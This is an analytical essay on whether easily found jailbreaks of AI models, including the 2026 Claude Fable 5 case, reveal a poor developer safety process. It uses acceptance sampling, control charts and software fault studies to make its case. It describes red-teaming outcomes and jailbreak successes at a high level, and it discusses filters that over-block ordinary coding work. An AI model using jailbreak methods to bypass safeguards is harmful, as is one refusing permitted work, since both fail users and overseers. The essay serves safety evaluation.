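# What easily found jailbreaks reveal about an AI developer's safety process

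## Late jailbreak findings and the question they raise

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model that can help a hospital find security holes in its software can also help a thief find them. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore add safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, filtering what users send and what the model returns, monitoring for misuse, and controlling accounts. People keep getting around these safeguards. When that happens late in development or in the first days after release, observers often conclude that the developer's earlier safety work was poor. That conclusion is sometimes right, and auditors and regulators need to know when it is.

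Some jailbreaks unlock the answer to only one question, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the testing work of the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, as opposed to a single instance of a model writing something toxic.

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system to find its flaws, but it usually does not repair them. At Microsoft, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. A red team also needs to know what the product is supposed to refuse so that it can judge whether an output is a breach. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards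 System-Level Safety*, argue for testing against a written safety specification, since a brainstorming tool for novelists may properly produce material that a maths tutor for children should not.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this timeline and argues that the finding was minor because many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

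A separate public jailbreak claim had appeared within days of the launch, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed it. The title of a Schneier on Security blog post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), reflects the common reaction. But researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both descriptions could be accurate, because "within days" measures the time since release, and a model that thousands of people attack on its first afternoon will be jailbroken in fewer days than one that attracts little interest.

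### From training data to release

Fable 5's development is convenient to follow because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) documents most of the stages. Anthropic cleaned and filtered its training text throughout training. Filtering can itself be a safety measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving benign ones, though how precisely this works in practice is unclear. Post-training then turned the raw text predictor into an assistant with particular habits, including refusal.

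To decide what to block, Anthropic next sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It then built a filter with two parts. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of harmful exchanges, altered some of them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and kept adding new attacks from its automated red team.

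All of this is upstream safety work, meaning everything done before final testing that determines how many flaws reach it. It includes early tests, such as running an automated attacker and adding its successful attacks to the filter's training data. Running the same program against the finished product is inspection. Anthropic reports an inspection result in which its automated attacker completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks against an older model, Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5.

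In a public contest with prizes, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. They found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded, although the contestants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

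The UK institute did better. Its red team tested the launch version of the safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that drew answers to single hacking questions. About two days later it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. The institute warned that these times do not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because the testing window was short and its methods needed adapting. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts. Whether they did depends on whether a single answer counts as a break, which a specification has to define.

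A late finding is a flaw that turns up in final pre-release testing or after release, so the institute's jailbreak and Amazon's both count as late. Both were also escapes, meaning flaws that the developer's own tests missed and somebody else found.

Other developers go through similar stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered protections, made up of refusal training, filters and after-the-fact detection, and repeat tests of every jailbreak from earlier rounds. It also reports that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Layered protections make a jailbreak finding harder to interpret. In OpenAI's tests, the Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak requests for hacking help. The other 8.5% got past the model's training, but in normal use they would still have had to get past the filters.

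### Easy, late and severe

An easy finding is one that took little effort, measured in expert time, queries or money, and it usually relies on publicly known methods. Ease is a separate matter from how late the finding came and from how much harm it could do. Some invented cases:

| What happens | Effort | Timing | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months before launch, an engineer tries a published jailbreak on an interim version and gets dangerous help across the whole of biology | Easy | Early | Severe |
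| A week after launch, a user rewords a request and gets a routine code check that the filter blocks only as a precaution | Easy | Late | Mild |
| A week after launch, a student with a published method gets the same dangerous biology help | Easy | Late | Severe |
| Six specialists work for two months after launch and build a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | Hard | Late | Severe |
| In final testing, a contractor spends three weeks getting the model to insult a politician | Hard | Late | Mild |

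The engineer and the student used the same method and got the same answers, but the student's discovery is the one that should worry a regulator. The engineer's arguably counts in the developer's favour, because somebody looked early enough to act on what they found.

Amazon's finding is hard to classify. It came late, and Anthropic calls it mild, but how easy it was to find is less clear. The technique sounds simple in Anthropic's account, but Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the researchers spent finding it.

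Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The scores are then added together. The total makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but it is less helpful for judging a developer, because a jailbreak that gives anyone a modest capability could score about the same as one that gives a grave capability but takes months to unlock.

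### From one finding to the whole process

When a jailbreak is easy to find, critics usually take it as a sign that the developer's safeguards are weak, and take weak safeguards as a sign that the process behind them is weak.

If somebody breaks a model in an afternoon with a method from a public forum, the safeguards evidently do not stop that method, and it is reasonable to suspect that they do not stop similar ones. More testing can check this claim about the product. A claim about the developer's safety process requires a further inference, because the same jailbreak could have several explanations. The developer may never have tried the public methods, may have tried them and been unable to fix what it found, or may have known about the weakness and released the model anyway. These are different failings, and the last may not be a failing at all. Manufacturers have long had to infer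 problems in a process from defects in its products, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming urged them to stop depending on inspection for quality.

There are several possible explanations besides a bad process, and luck is the simplest. A language model's output is partly random, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a tester who has found a prompt that works may not know how likely it is to work again. Suppose, unrealistically, that each of the 100,000 attempts in the public contest had the same independent 1 in 50,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is two. If the contest were run many times against the same safeguards, about one run in seven would end with no successes and about one in seven with four or more. Reporters would describe these runs very differently, even though the product was the same. Luck is a much poorer explanation for a published method that works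 nine times out of ten.

Unusually thorough testing can also make sound safeguards look bad, though it can't explain a flaw that turns up in the first twenty minutes. Two of the firms that tested safeguards very similar to Fable 5's got different results. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of the model and failed. Trajectory Labs already had an attack that worked on an earlier version, spent five days adapting it to the launch configuration, and got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but if Anthropic had hired only 10a Labs, its record would look cleaner without its safeguards being any better. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts the total red-teaming before launch at thousands of hours. A developer that invites no outside testers will have fewer late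 findings to explain, at least until release.

A late jailbreak finding may reflect luck or thorough testing rather than weak safeguards. Even where the safeguards are weak, the process may be sound, because the developer may have left the weakness there on purpose. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more jailbreaks but also annoys more legitimate users. The new filter Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary coding work, and The Decoder notes that users had already found the model too restrictive. A competent developer that chose a narrower margin would probably have more late findings.

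Developers also choose where to focus their effort. Davies describes a model that the UK institute's testers took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies says this is how a model can look robust in its developer's documents and broken on social media shortly afterwards.

The trade-off is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because a developer can make a model safer while also reducing how often it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. A developer that blames a jailbreak on the trade-off should be able to provide its refusal rates and show what it gained in exchange.

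The flaw may also be one that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It has an interest in saying so, but outside evidence supports the claim. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. The share of their attempts judged to have worked ran as high as 88%. We can learn little about any one developer from a weakness that all developers share.

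This explanation accounts for why jailbreaks exist much better than for how little effort some of them take. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that the work of securing these systems will never be complete, and they give defenders the more modest goal of making attacks take more effort than they are worth. By that standard, we learn almost nothing about a developer from the fact that someone jailbroke its model, but we might learn a good deal if it took them ten minutes with a published method.

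### Developers A and B

Suppose two developers release similar models in the same month. Outsiders report six jailbreaks in each model between final testing and the end of its first month on sale.

Before training began, Developer A decided what its model must refuse. It filtered its data, built its filters alongside the model, attacked every interim version, and found and fixed 140 flaws before final testing. It then paid outside red teams for 1,500 hours of work, in which they found the six jailbreaks.

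Developer B started work on safeguards three weeks before launch. It bought a filter, ran one published list of attack prompts, fixed the ten flaws this revealed, and gave outside testers 30 hours to look for jailbreaks. They also found six.

Company A's testers needed 250 hours per finding and Company B's needed five, but both companies reported the same number of findings. A regulator could not tell from that number alone which company had done the safety work.

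## What inspection results show about a production process

For at least a century, manufacturers have faced the same problem the regulator has with Developers A and B. In the 1920s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories began to work out what a buyer or plant manager can properly conclude from a count of defective parts.

Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, separated two uses of inspection data. An enumerative study estimates how many units in an existing collection belong to some class, for example to help a buyer pay a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study provides a basis for changing the process to improve future products. Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to stay on sale is an enumerative question, but it is an analytic question whether to trust the developer's next model.

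### Accepting or rejecting a lot

Acceptance sampling means deciding whether to accept a delivery after inspecting only part of it. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested would have risked malfunctions in battle.

The buyer first needs to define a lot. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) defines it as a collection of pieces from a common source that the supplier offers for inspection at one time, and advises against mixing pieces made under different conditions. An inspector then draws n pieces at random from the lot, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if there are no more than c.

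Suppose each piece has the same chance p of being defective, independently of the others. The probability of accepting the lot is then the probability of finding any number of defects from 0 up to c:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces from n. For a plan that samples 50 pieces and accepts on at most one defect, the formula reduces to (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹, which gives these results:

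| Supplier's defect rate | Chance that the plan accepts a lot |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 3% |

If the buyer will accept a 1% defect rate, the sampling plan wrongly rejects about one in eleven lots at that rate. It also accepts more than a quarter of the lots from a supplier with a 5% defect rate. A larger sample can reduce both errors, but only inspecting every item eliminates them.

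Accepting a lot only when its sample has no defects is an inefficient way to get protection. Dodge and Romig considered a supplier that normally has 0.45% defects and ships lots of 1,000, where the buyer will tolerate a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defects. One plan that meets this target samples 75 pieces and allows no defects. It rejects 29% of the supplier's ordinary lots, and someone must then inspect every piece in those lots, so the plan averages 340 inspections per lot. A plan that samples 170 pieces and allows two defects gives the same protection with an average of 205 inspections.

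The protection a random sample gives depends much more on its absolute size than on the fraction of the lot inspected, and the textbook *Statistical Quality Control* warns that judging by the fraction is a common mistake. If a buyer inspects 10% of each lot and allows no defects in the sample, a lot with 4% defects passes 81% of the time when it holds 50 pieces and less than 2% of the time when it holds 1,000.

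Dodge and Romig used the number of defects in a sample to decide what the inspector should do next, not to estimate the quality of the lot. Their routine gives good results over many repetitions, but somebody judging one AI model from one batch of jailbreak reports cannot rely on repetition.

### Common and special causes

After deciding about one lot, the manufacturer still has to work out what, if anything, to change. Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) begins with handwriting. Nobody can write the letter *a* ten times identically, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and there are many other small influences. Yet one person's letters vary within a recognisable range and differ from another person's. Shewhart calls a process controlled when we can use past experience to predict, within limits, how it will vary, so a factory that reliably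 produces 20% scrap is under control by his definition.

Deming used the term "common causes" for the many small influences that are built into a process and make its output vary. Special causes are particular and traceable, such as a worn tool or a bad shipment of wire. Shewhart called the two kinds chance causes and assignable causes. An engineer can find and remove a special cause, but reducing common-cause variation means redesigning the process. A manager who looks for a special cause behind every ordinary fluctuation is wasting effort.

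To tell chance variation from signs of trouble, Shewhart plotted results in time order between two control limits, which engineers now usually set three standard deviations above and below the average. He gave a year of monthly figures for two types of apparatus. Type A averaged 1.1% defective and type B just under 1%, and both had peaks of 3.0% and 2.8%. But inspectors checked about 480 pieces of type A in an average month and only about 150 of type B, so chance alone could move type B's figures much further. Each of type B's peaks consisted of three defective pieces. Three standard deviations above the average is about 2.5% for type A and 3.3% for type B, so only type A's peaks were a reason to look for trouble.

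Shewhart thought that no theorem could justify the limits, only experience with them in factories. In a study of about thirty telephone items, engineers tracked down the causes of results that fell outside the limits, and the average defect rate fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% by 1926. That is decent evidence that a result outside the limits is worth investigating. He offered only a couple of cases to show that a result inside them is not. In one, engineers removed several causes of variation in an insulating material until every result fell inside the limits, then found no more causes despite considerable further work.

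### The red bead experiment

In the early 1980s, Deming began teaching these ideas with a demonstration in which volunteers play factory workers. Each dips a paddle with 50 hollows into a bin of beads, 20% of them red, and the red beads that come up count as defects. The workers have no way to avoid the red beads, so they "can do no better than the system," according to SPC for Excel's *The Red Bead Experiment*. The Deming Institute's *Red Bead Experiment* lists the fallacy of rating and ranking people among the demonstration's lessons.

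A paddle will hold 50 × 0.2 = 10 red beads on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.83. The control limits are therefore 10 ± 8.5, or about 1.5 and 18.5. An exercise from the University of Alberta instead centres the chart on the average of the 24 results that six workers produce over four days, which is safer because the paddle may not pick up colours in exact proportion. Within the limits, chance alone can make some workers look more skilled than others. On an ordinary day the best of six workers will draw six or seven red beads and the worst thirteen or fourteen, so a manager who knew nothing about the bin would see one worker making twice as many defects as another.

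Ranking the workers is a mistake because the order reflects only luck. Martin points out that somebody will always be above average and that a worker's position can change from one period to the next. If the manager gives the top worker a bonus and dismisses the bottom one, the next day's workers will still draw from a bin in which 20% of the beads are red.

Ranking AI developers by their jailbreaks can still be reasonable. Deming's workers all drew from the same bin, but developers have their own data, filters and staff, and a regulator wants to know how much these differ. Control limits can also miss large differences. A worker secretly given a bin with 30% red beads would average 15 red beads per draw, half again as many as the others, but would exceed the upper limit on only about one draw in seven. Detecting the difference usually takes repeated draws, and a regulator who has seen one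 release from each developer has roughly one draw from each.

### Process capability

The red bead process is stable and still makes far too many defects. Engineers use capability indices to measure how reliably a stable process produces output within its required limits. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines them for a part whose measurement must lie between a lower limit (LSL) and an upper limit (USL), and whose measurements follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

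Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

Cp compares the width of the specification limits with the spread of the process. Cpk also accounts for where the process sits within those limits, and the two indices are equal when the mean is exactly in the middle. In that case, an index of 1 means that 2,700 parts per million fall outside the limits, and an index of 1.33 means that 64 do. Raising the index by a third therefore cuts defects about fortyfold.

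NIST gives an example of a process with specification limits of 8 and 20, a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. Its Cp of 1.0 sounds acceptable, but the mean is too close to the upper limit, so Cpk is only 0.67 and about 2.3% of parts will fail.

These figures predict future output only if the process does not change. Suppose an engineer centres the same machine at 14 and correctly calculates a Cpk of 1 from a month of output. If a tool then slips and the mean moves to 19, nearly a third of the parts will exceed the upper limit, and the engineer could not have predicted this from last month's Cpk. For this reason ASTM, which publishes technical standards, tells engineers to establish whether a process is in control before they evaluate its capability.

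AI developers rarely have a process stable enough to meet this condition. They change the training data, the filters and often the list of things to refuse between models, so even a control chart of successive releases would mix results from several processes. Critics who call a developer's process incapable based on one release have not first shown that the process is stable.

### Mood's theorem

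The critics draw conclusions about undiscovered flaws from the flaws that people have found. In statistical terms, the question is whether the two have a positive covariance, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. Alexander Mood published the main result in 1943. Suppose an inspector draws n pieces at random from a lot of N. The sample contains r defects, and the other N − n pieces contain s. The question is then whether a high r should lead the inspector to expect a high s.

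Surprisingly, the answer is no if the process gives every piece the same fixed chance p of being defective, independently of the rest. The sample and the remainder are then like two separate sets of tosses of one coin whose bias is already known. A run of heads in the first set doesn't change what to expect from the second, so

Cov(r, s) = 0 when p is fixed

The theorem also holds when the inspector draws from a finite lot that already contains a fixed number of defects. Barnett (1991) proves this in *The Validity of Sampling Theory* by averaging over all the numbers of defects the lot might contain.

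In an example from *Statistical Quality Control*, a supplier's product is 4% defective and arrives in lots of 50. The buyer inspects five pieces from each lot and rejects the lot if any of them is bad. This rule rejects 18.5% of lots, and the accepted lots are 3.6% defective. That small improvement comes entirely from the five pieces that passed inspection. The other 45 are 4% defective on average whether the lot is accepted or rejected, so the buyer learns nothing about them from the inspection.

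Now let p vary from one producer to another. For any single producer r and s are still independent, with averages of np and (N − n)p. Across producers, though, both averages go up and down with p. The law of total covariance splits the overall covariance into the average covariance within producers and the covariance between the producers' averages:

Cov(r, s) = E[Cov(r, s | p)] + Cov(np, (N − n)p)

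The first term is zero, as before. In the second, n and N − n are constants and can come outside, which leaves

Cov(r, s) = n(N − n)Var(p)

Since n and N − n are only sizes, how much an inspector can learn about unseen defects from the ones in the sample depends on Var(p), the variance of the defect rate across producers. If every producer has the same defect rate, whether high or low, the inspector can learn nothing about the unseen defects this way.

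Suppose buyers in two markets use the plan from earlier, sampling 50 pieces from each lot of 1,000 and accepting the lot if at most one is defective. In one market, every producer has a 3% defect rate, so the 950 uninspected pieces contain 28.5 defects on average, whether the lot passes or fails. In the other, half the producers have a 1% rate and half have a 5% rate, so the average rate is still 3%. Of every 1,000 lots from each group, about 911 from the better producers pass and about 279 from the worse ones. The uninspected pieces contain about 18 defects on average in a passing lot and about 43 in a failing lot. The same inspection therefore helps buyers predict defects in the uninspected pieces only in the market where producers differ.

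Even under the theorem, a sample contains information about the lot, because the sample is part of the lot. Barnett was replying to a trade magazine article that took the theorem too far and concluded that a sample contains no such information. With p fixed, the expected total number of defects in the lot after inspection is r + (N − n)p, so each defect found adds one to it. Likewise, a known jailbreak is a flaw in the product, whether or not it implies anything about other flaws.

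If an inspector instead knows that a lot contains exactly ten defects, finding four leaves six, so the covariance between defects found and defects remaining is negative. People who discuss AI safety tend to switch between these assumptions without noticing. A long list of patched jailbreaks seems reassuring if the model started with a fixed number of flaws, because fewer are left. It seems alarming if models vary a lot in quality, because a bad model would produce a long list.

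Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reported that in his experience a defect rate p that changes from lot to lot was usually more realistic than a fixed one. He also pointed out that if a process normally runs at one satisfactory rate and never goes out of control, the manufacturer should accept every lot without inspection. For a process that normally runs at a satisfactory rate, sampling is worth paying for only as protection against the occasional period when something breaks.

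Hald's variation between lots differs from variation between producers. If a good factory has a bad week, an inspector who finds many defects in that week's lot should expect more in the rest of it, but not necessarily in next month's. Suppose each lot's defect rate equals its producer's long-run average plus a deviation specific to that lot, unrelated to the deviations in other lots. The covariance between defects in a sample of n pieces and defects in m pieces from the same producer's next lot is then nm times the variance of the producers' long-run averages. The lot-specific deviations do not affect this covariance. Similarly, an easy jailbreak might be good evidence that a rushed release has other holes but poor evidence about the developer's next model. To draw conclusions about the next model, a critic needs evidence that developers differ persistently.

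### Inspect everything or nothing

If sampling a steady process reveals nothing about the unsampled parts, it makes little sense to inspect some parts and not others. Deming turned this into an all-or-none rule, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. Let p be the probability that a part is defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product because a defective part got into it. Leaving a part uninspected costs p × k₂ on average, so inspection saves money if p is greater than k₁/k₂. Because p is the same for every part, it is cheapest to inspect either all of them or none.

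In Deming's example, a television manufacturer spent $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and would have spent $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing would have saved money if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so testing all of them wasted nearly $18 for every 60 circuits. In a second example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking would save money if more than one transaction in 2,000 contained a mistake. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store should have checked every transaction.

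The rule assumes that a final test will catch any product with a bad part in it and that the supplier's process is in control. A buyer who chooses "no inspection" therefore still has to inspect enough to know that the process is in control. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic but doubts that anyone can accurately estimate the cost of accepting a defect, since most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

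Baudin also calculates that a defect-free sample adds little confidence when the supplier is excellent. If three of the last million parts were defective, the next lot of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. Inspecting 260 of them without finding a defect raises that chance to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% requires inspecting 760. But a single defect would be strong evidence that something at the supplier had changed, and Baudin would then inspect every part until the supplier fixed the problem.

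AI developers are at the other extreme, where universal jailbreaks are so common that finding one more is hardly a sign that something has changed. The all-or-none rule doesn't help here either. For a method that could help somebody make a biological weapon, k₂ is so large that almost any chance of a flaw would justify complete inspection, but complete inspection is impossible because people can write endless different inputs.

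### Deming's third point and AI safety

The third of Deming's fourteen points for managers is to stop depending on inspection and to remove the need for mass inspection by building quality into the product in the first place (Institute for Manufacturing, *Deming's 14 points*). Few manufacturers would now disagree. But Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that final inspection never completely disappeared and that carmakers still test every engine.

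*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a 2026 post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, applies the third point to AI. It classes red-teaming, evaluation suites, output filters and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) as forms of inspection. The post argues that all of these are necessary, but that none acts inside the model, where failures form. It also argues that AI is a harder case than earlier industries because developers release models to hundreds of millions of people within months, those people type things the developers never imagined, and even the developers can't read most of what goes on inside the models. It proposes technology that stabilises the model's internal state during training and use to prevent these failures.

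The author's team is developing a product of this kind, called ATLAS. The post warns executives that such technology will soon make their red-teaming budgets obsolete, but it gives no test results for ATLAS. The post is a sales pitch, and parts of its argument are wrong for other reasons.

Training on human feedback changes the model, so it is part of production, not inspection. Red-teaming can also be part of production when a developer trains its filter on the attacks that worked, as Anthropic did. Deming wanted manufacturers to use inspection results the same way.

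The difficulty with testing at scale is that test prompts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. The author complains instead that developers test a tiny fraction of what users will type, but a small fraction is no problem in itself, as the textbook's figures for production lots of different sizes show. A random sample of a few thousand conversations would give a good estimate of how often ordinary use goes wrong, even with a billion conversations a day.

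The historical cases don't quite fit Deming's lesson either, because they were faults of design. The post cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose engine position changed how the aircraft handled, and the drug thalidomide. Every 737 MAX had its engines in the same place and every dose of thalidomide contained the same drug, so a control chart on the production line could have shown nothing wrong. These cases are good reasons to test designs early and thoroughly.

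In a reply of 30 April 2026, Remy Wehrung agreed that AI safety relies too heavily on inspection but doubted that better architecture would replace inspection. Wehrung argued that mature high-stakes industries end up with layers of protection, combining guarantees in the design with monitoring during use and oversight afterwards. This position is stronger because it fits what carmakers do, and because someone still has to attack a model to test its developer's claim that it cannot fail.

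### Where the analogy breaks down

Acceptance sampling applies to batches of pieces, but an AI model is a single design. Every copy of Fable 5 has the same internal parameters, so inspecting fifty copies would be no better than inspecting one. To use the formulas, we have to treat something else as the piece, and the obvious choice is a single attack attempt. An attempt counts as "defective" if the attack succeeds, and p is then the attack success rate.

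But jailbreak attempts on the same model are not independent. If one wording gets past a filter, slight variations on it probably will too. A tester who finds one jailbreak should therefore expect to find similar ones, even if all developers were equally careful. The success rate varies between families of attack, and in the covariance formula this variation takes the place of differences between producers. It makes a jailbreak stronger evidence about the model, but not about the developer.

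Dodge and Romig's theory also assumes that inspectors choose pieces at random and never overlook a defect. Red teams look where they expect a weakness, abandon what fails and build on what works, and they sometimes miss defects. Suppose one in a million inputs of some kind would get a dangerous answer. An inspector who tried fifty at random would accept the model almost every time, while an expert who understood the filter might find a working input within a few hours. For the same reason, the two successes in 100,000 attempts at Anthropic's public contest do not show a defect rate of 0.002%, because the attempts were not a random sample. The contest measures how much effort a determined group of people put in for each success, which a factory's defect count does not measure.

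The last difference is that every user of a model with a jailbreak has the flawed product, whereas if 1% of relays are defective, 99 buyers in 100 get a good one. One person can also make the jailbreak available to all the other users by publishing the method. The average defect rate, which acceptance plans are meant to limit, is therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm.

However, when a model runs on its developer's own computers, a repair can also reach every user. A relay manufacturer that discovers a fault has to recall the relays, whereas Anthropic retrained its filter after the Amazon report and could deploy the new one for every Fable 5 user at once. Late detection is therefore less damaging for such a model than it was for Deming's manufacturers, but anyone who used the jailbreak before the repair keeps whatever they got from it. A developer that has published its model's parameters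 for download cannot repair the copies that other people already hold.

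## What bug counts have and have not predicted in software

Software is a closer precedent for AI models than bullets or telephone relays, because every copy of a program contains the same flaws and testers hunt for them instead of sampling at random. An old rule of thumb in programming supports the critics who judge a developer by its jailbreaks. In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Glenford Myers wrote that the more errors testers have found in a section of a program, the more errors probably remain there. He advised going back to test that section harder.

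As with Mood's theorem, the rule can hold only if some sections are worse than others. A critique on the software testing site DevelopSense notes that Myers meant sections of source code. A language model has nothing quite like them. The nearest equivalent is probably a family of similar attacks, or a subject such as biology.

### Faults before and after release

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, tested several such rules on two releases of a telephone switching system. They randomly selected 140 new or modified modules (pieces of code that programmers maintain separately) from one release and 246 from the next. The first sample had 1,669 faults and the second had 3,646. For each module, they compared the faults that testers found before release with those that turned up during installation at customers' sites and in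 the first year of operation.

The modules with no later faults contained 93% of the early faults in one release and 77% in the other. This contradicts Myers's view, which implies that modules with many early faults should have many later ones. Fenton and Neil (1999) discussed these results in *Software metrics* before the results were formally published. They concluded that a module's fault density before release is "worse than nothing" as a measure of its quality, because a high figure is more likely to reflect extensive testing than poor work.

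The 93% is only slightly higher than it would be if early and later faults were unrelated. In that release, a tenth of the modules, with 12% of the code, contained every later fault, so the other 88% of the code would have contained about 88% of the early faults by chance. The figure is good evidence that early faults failed to predict later ones, but weak evidence that a high early count is a good sign.

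Two replications at the same company pointed the other way. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, studied three projects, in which the modules with no later faults contained only 36%, 29% and 13% of the early ones. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, then studied five releases of software for mobile telephone exchanges. Their figures also make it possible to compare each share of faults with the share of code it came from:

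| Release | Share of code with no later faults | Share of early faults in that code |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson, earlier release | 88% | 93% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 1 | 50% | 26% |
| Release 2 | 12% | 10% |
| Release 3 | 8% | 3% |
| Release 4 | 50% | 25% |
| Release 5 | 12% | 2% |

In all five of the newer releases, code with no later faults had also had fewer early faults than its size would suggest, as Myers would have predicted. The correlation between a module's early and later faults ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, though a few modules with very high counts may account for much of it. The later faults came only from tests at customers' sites, so the study doesn't cover faults that customers found once they were using the system.

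Faults clustered in all three studies. The fifth of the modules with the most faults contained between 60% and 80% of those that testers found before release. Andersson and Runeson suggested that some modules remain prone to faults throughout their lives because they are central to a system's design. That would explain why Myers's rule worked in their projects, but not why it failed in Fenton and Ohlsson's.

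### What testing effort does to the count

Fenton and Neil thought testing effort was the missing explanation, but Fenton and Ohlsson had no data on it, and the replications did not measure it either. A module with few early faults may be well built, or it may have had little testing.

Suppose one module contains 40 faults and another contains 20. If testers find 60% of the faults in each, they find 24 in the first and 12 in the second, leaving 16 and 8, so the module with more known faults also has more unknown ones. If they instead concentrate on the first module and find 90% of its faults but only 30% of the second's, they find 36 and 6, leaving 4 and 14. The first module then has six times as many known faults but fewer unknown ones, so customers should prefer it.

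A formula shows when each pattern wins. Let N be the average number of faults that a module's builders leave in it, and d the share that testers find. If N and d vary independently across modules, and faults occur independently of each other, then

Cov(found, left) = m(1 − m)Var(N) − Var(d)E[N²]

where m is the average of d. Differences in how well people built the modules make the covariance positive, while differences in how thoroughly people tested them make it negative. If half the modules average 20 faults and half average 40, and testers find 60% everywhere, the covariance is +24. If testers instead find 40% of the faults in some modules and 80% in others, equally often, it falls to −16. At 45% and 75% it is close to zero, and an analyst would see almost no relationship at all.

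So fairly ordinary differences in testing can hide or reverse a twofold difference in quality. This seems to have happened in a study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Galinac Grbac and colleagues, of consecutive projects by the same developers using the same tools. In one project, the modules that had looked cleaner in testing contained 94% of the faults found in the field, but the pattern did not recur in the next. Wu and colleagues traced the difference between the projects to how much effort had gone into review and testing.

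In the invented example, Developer A found 140 early flaws, while Developer B found only ten because it barely looked. A naive reading of Myers's rule would make A the worse developer.

In *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, Fenton and Neil complained that many statistical models of defects cover only part of the problem. They wanted models that treat introducing defects and finding them as separate processes. *New Directions* describes one such model, a network of linked probabilities based partly on data and partly on experts' judgement. Relying on judgement is a weakness, but leaving testing effort out of a model amounts to assuming that everybody tested equally hard, which is usually a worse guess.

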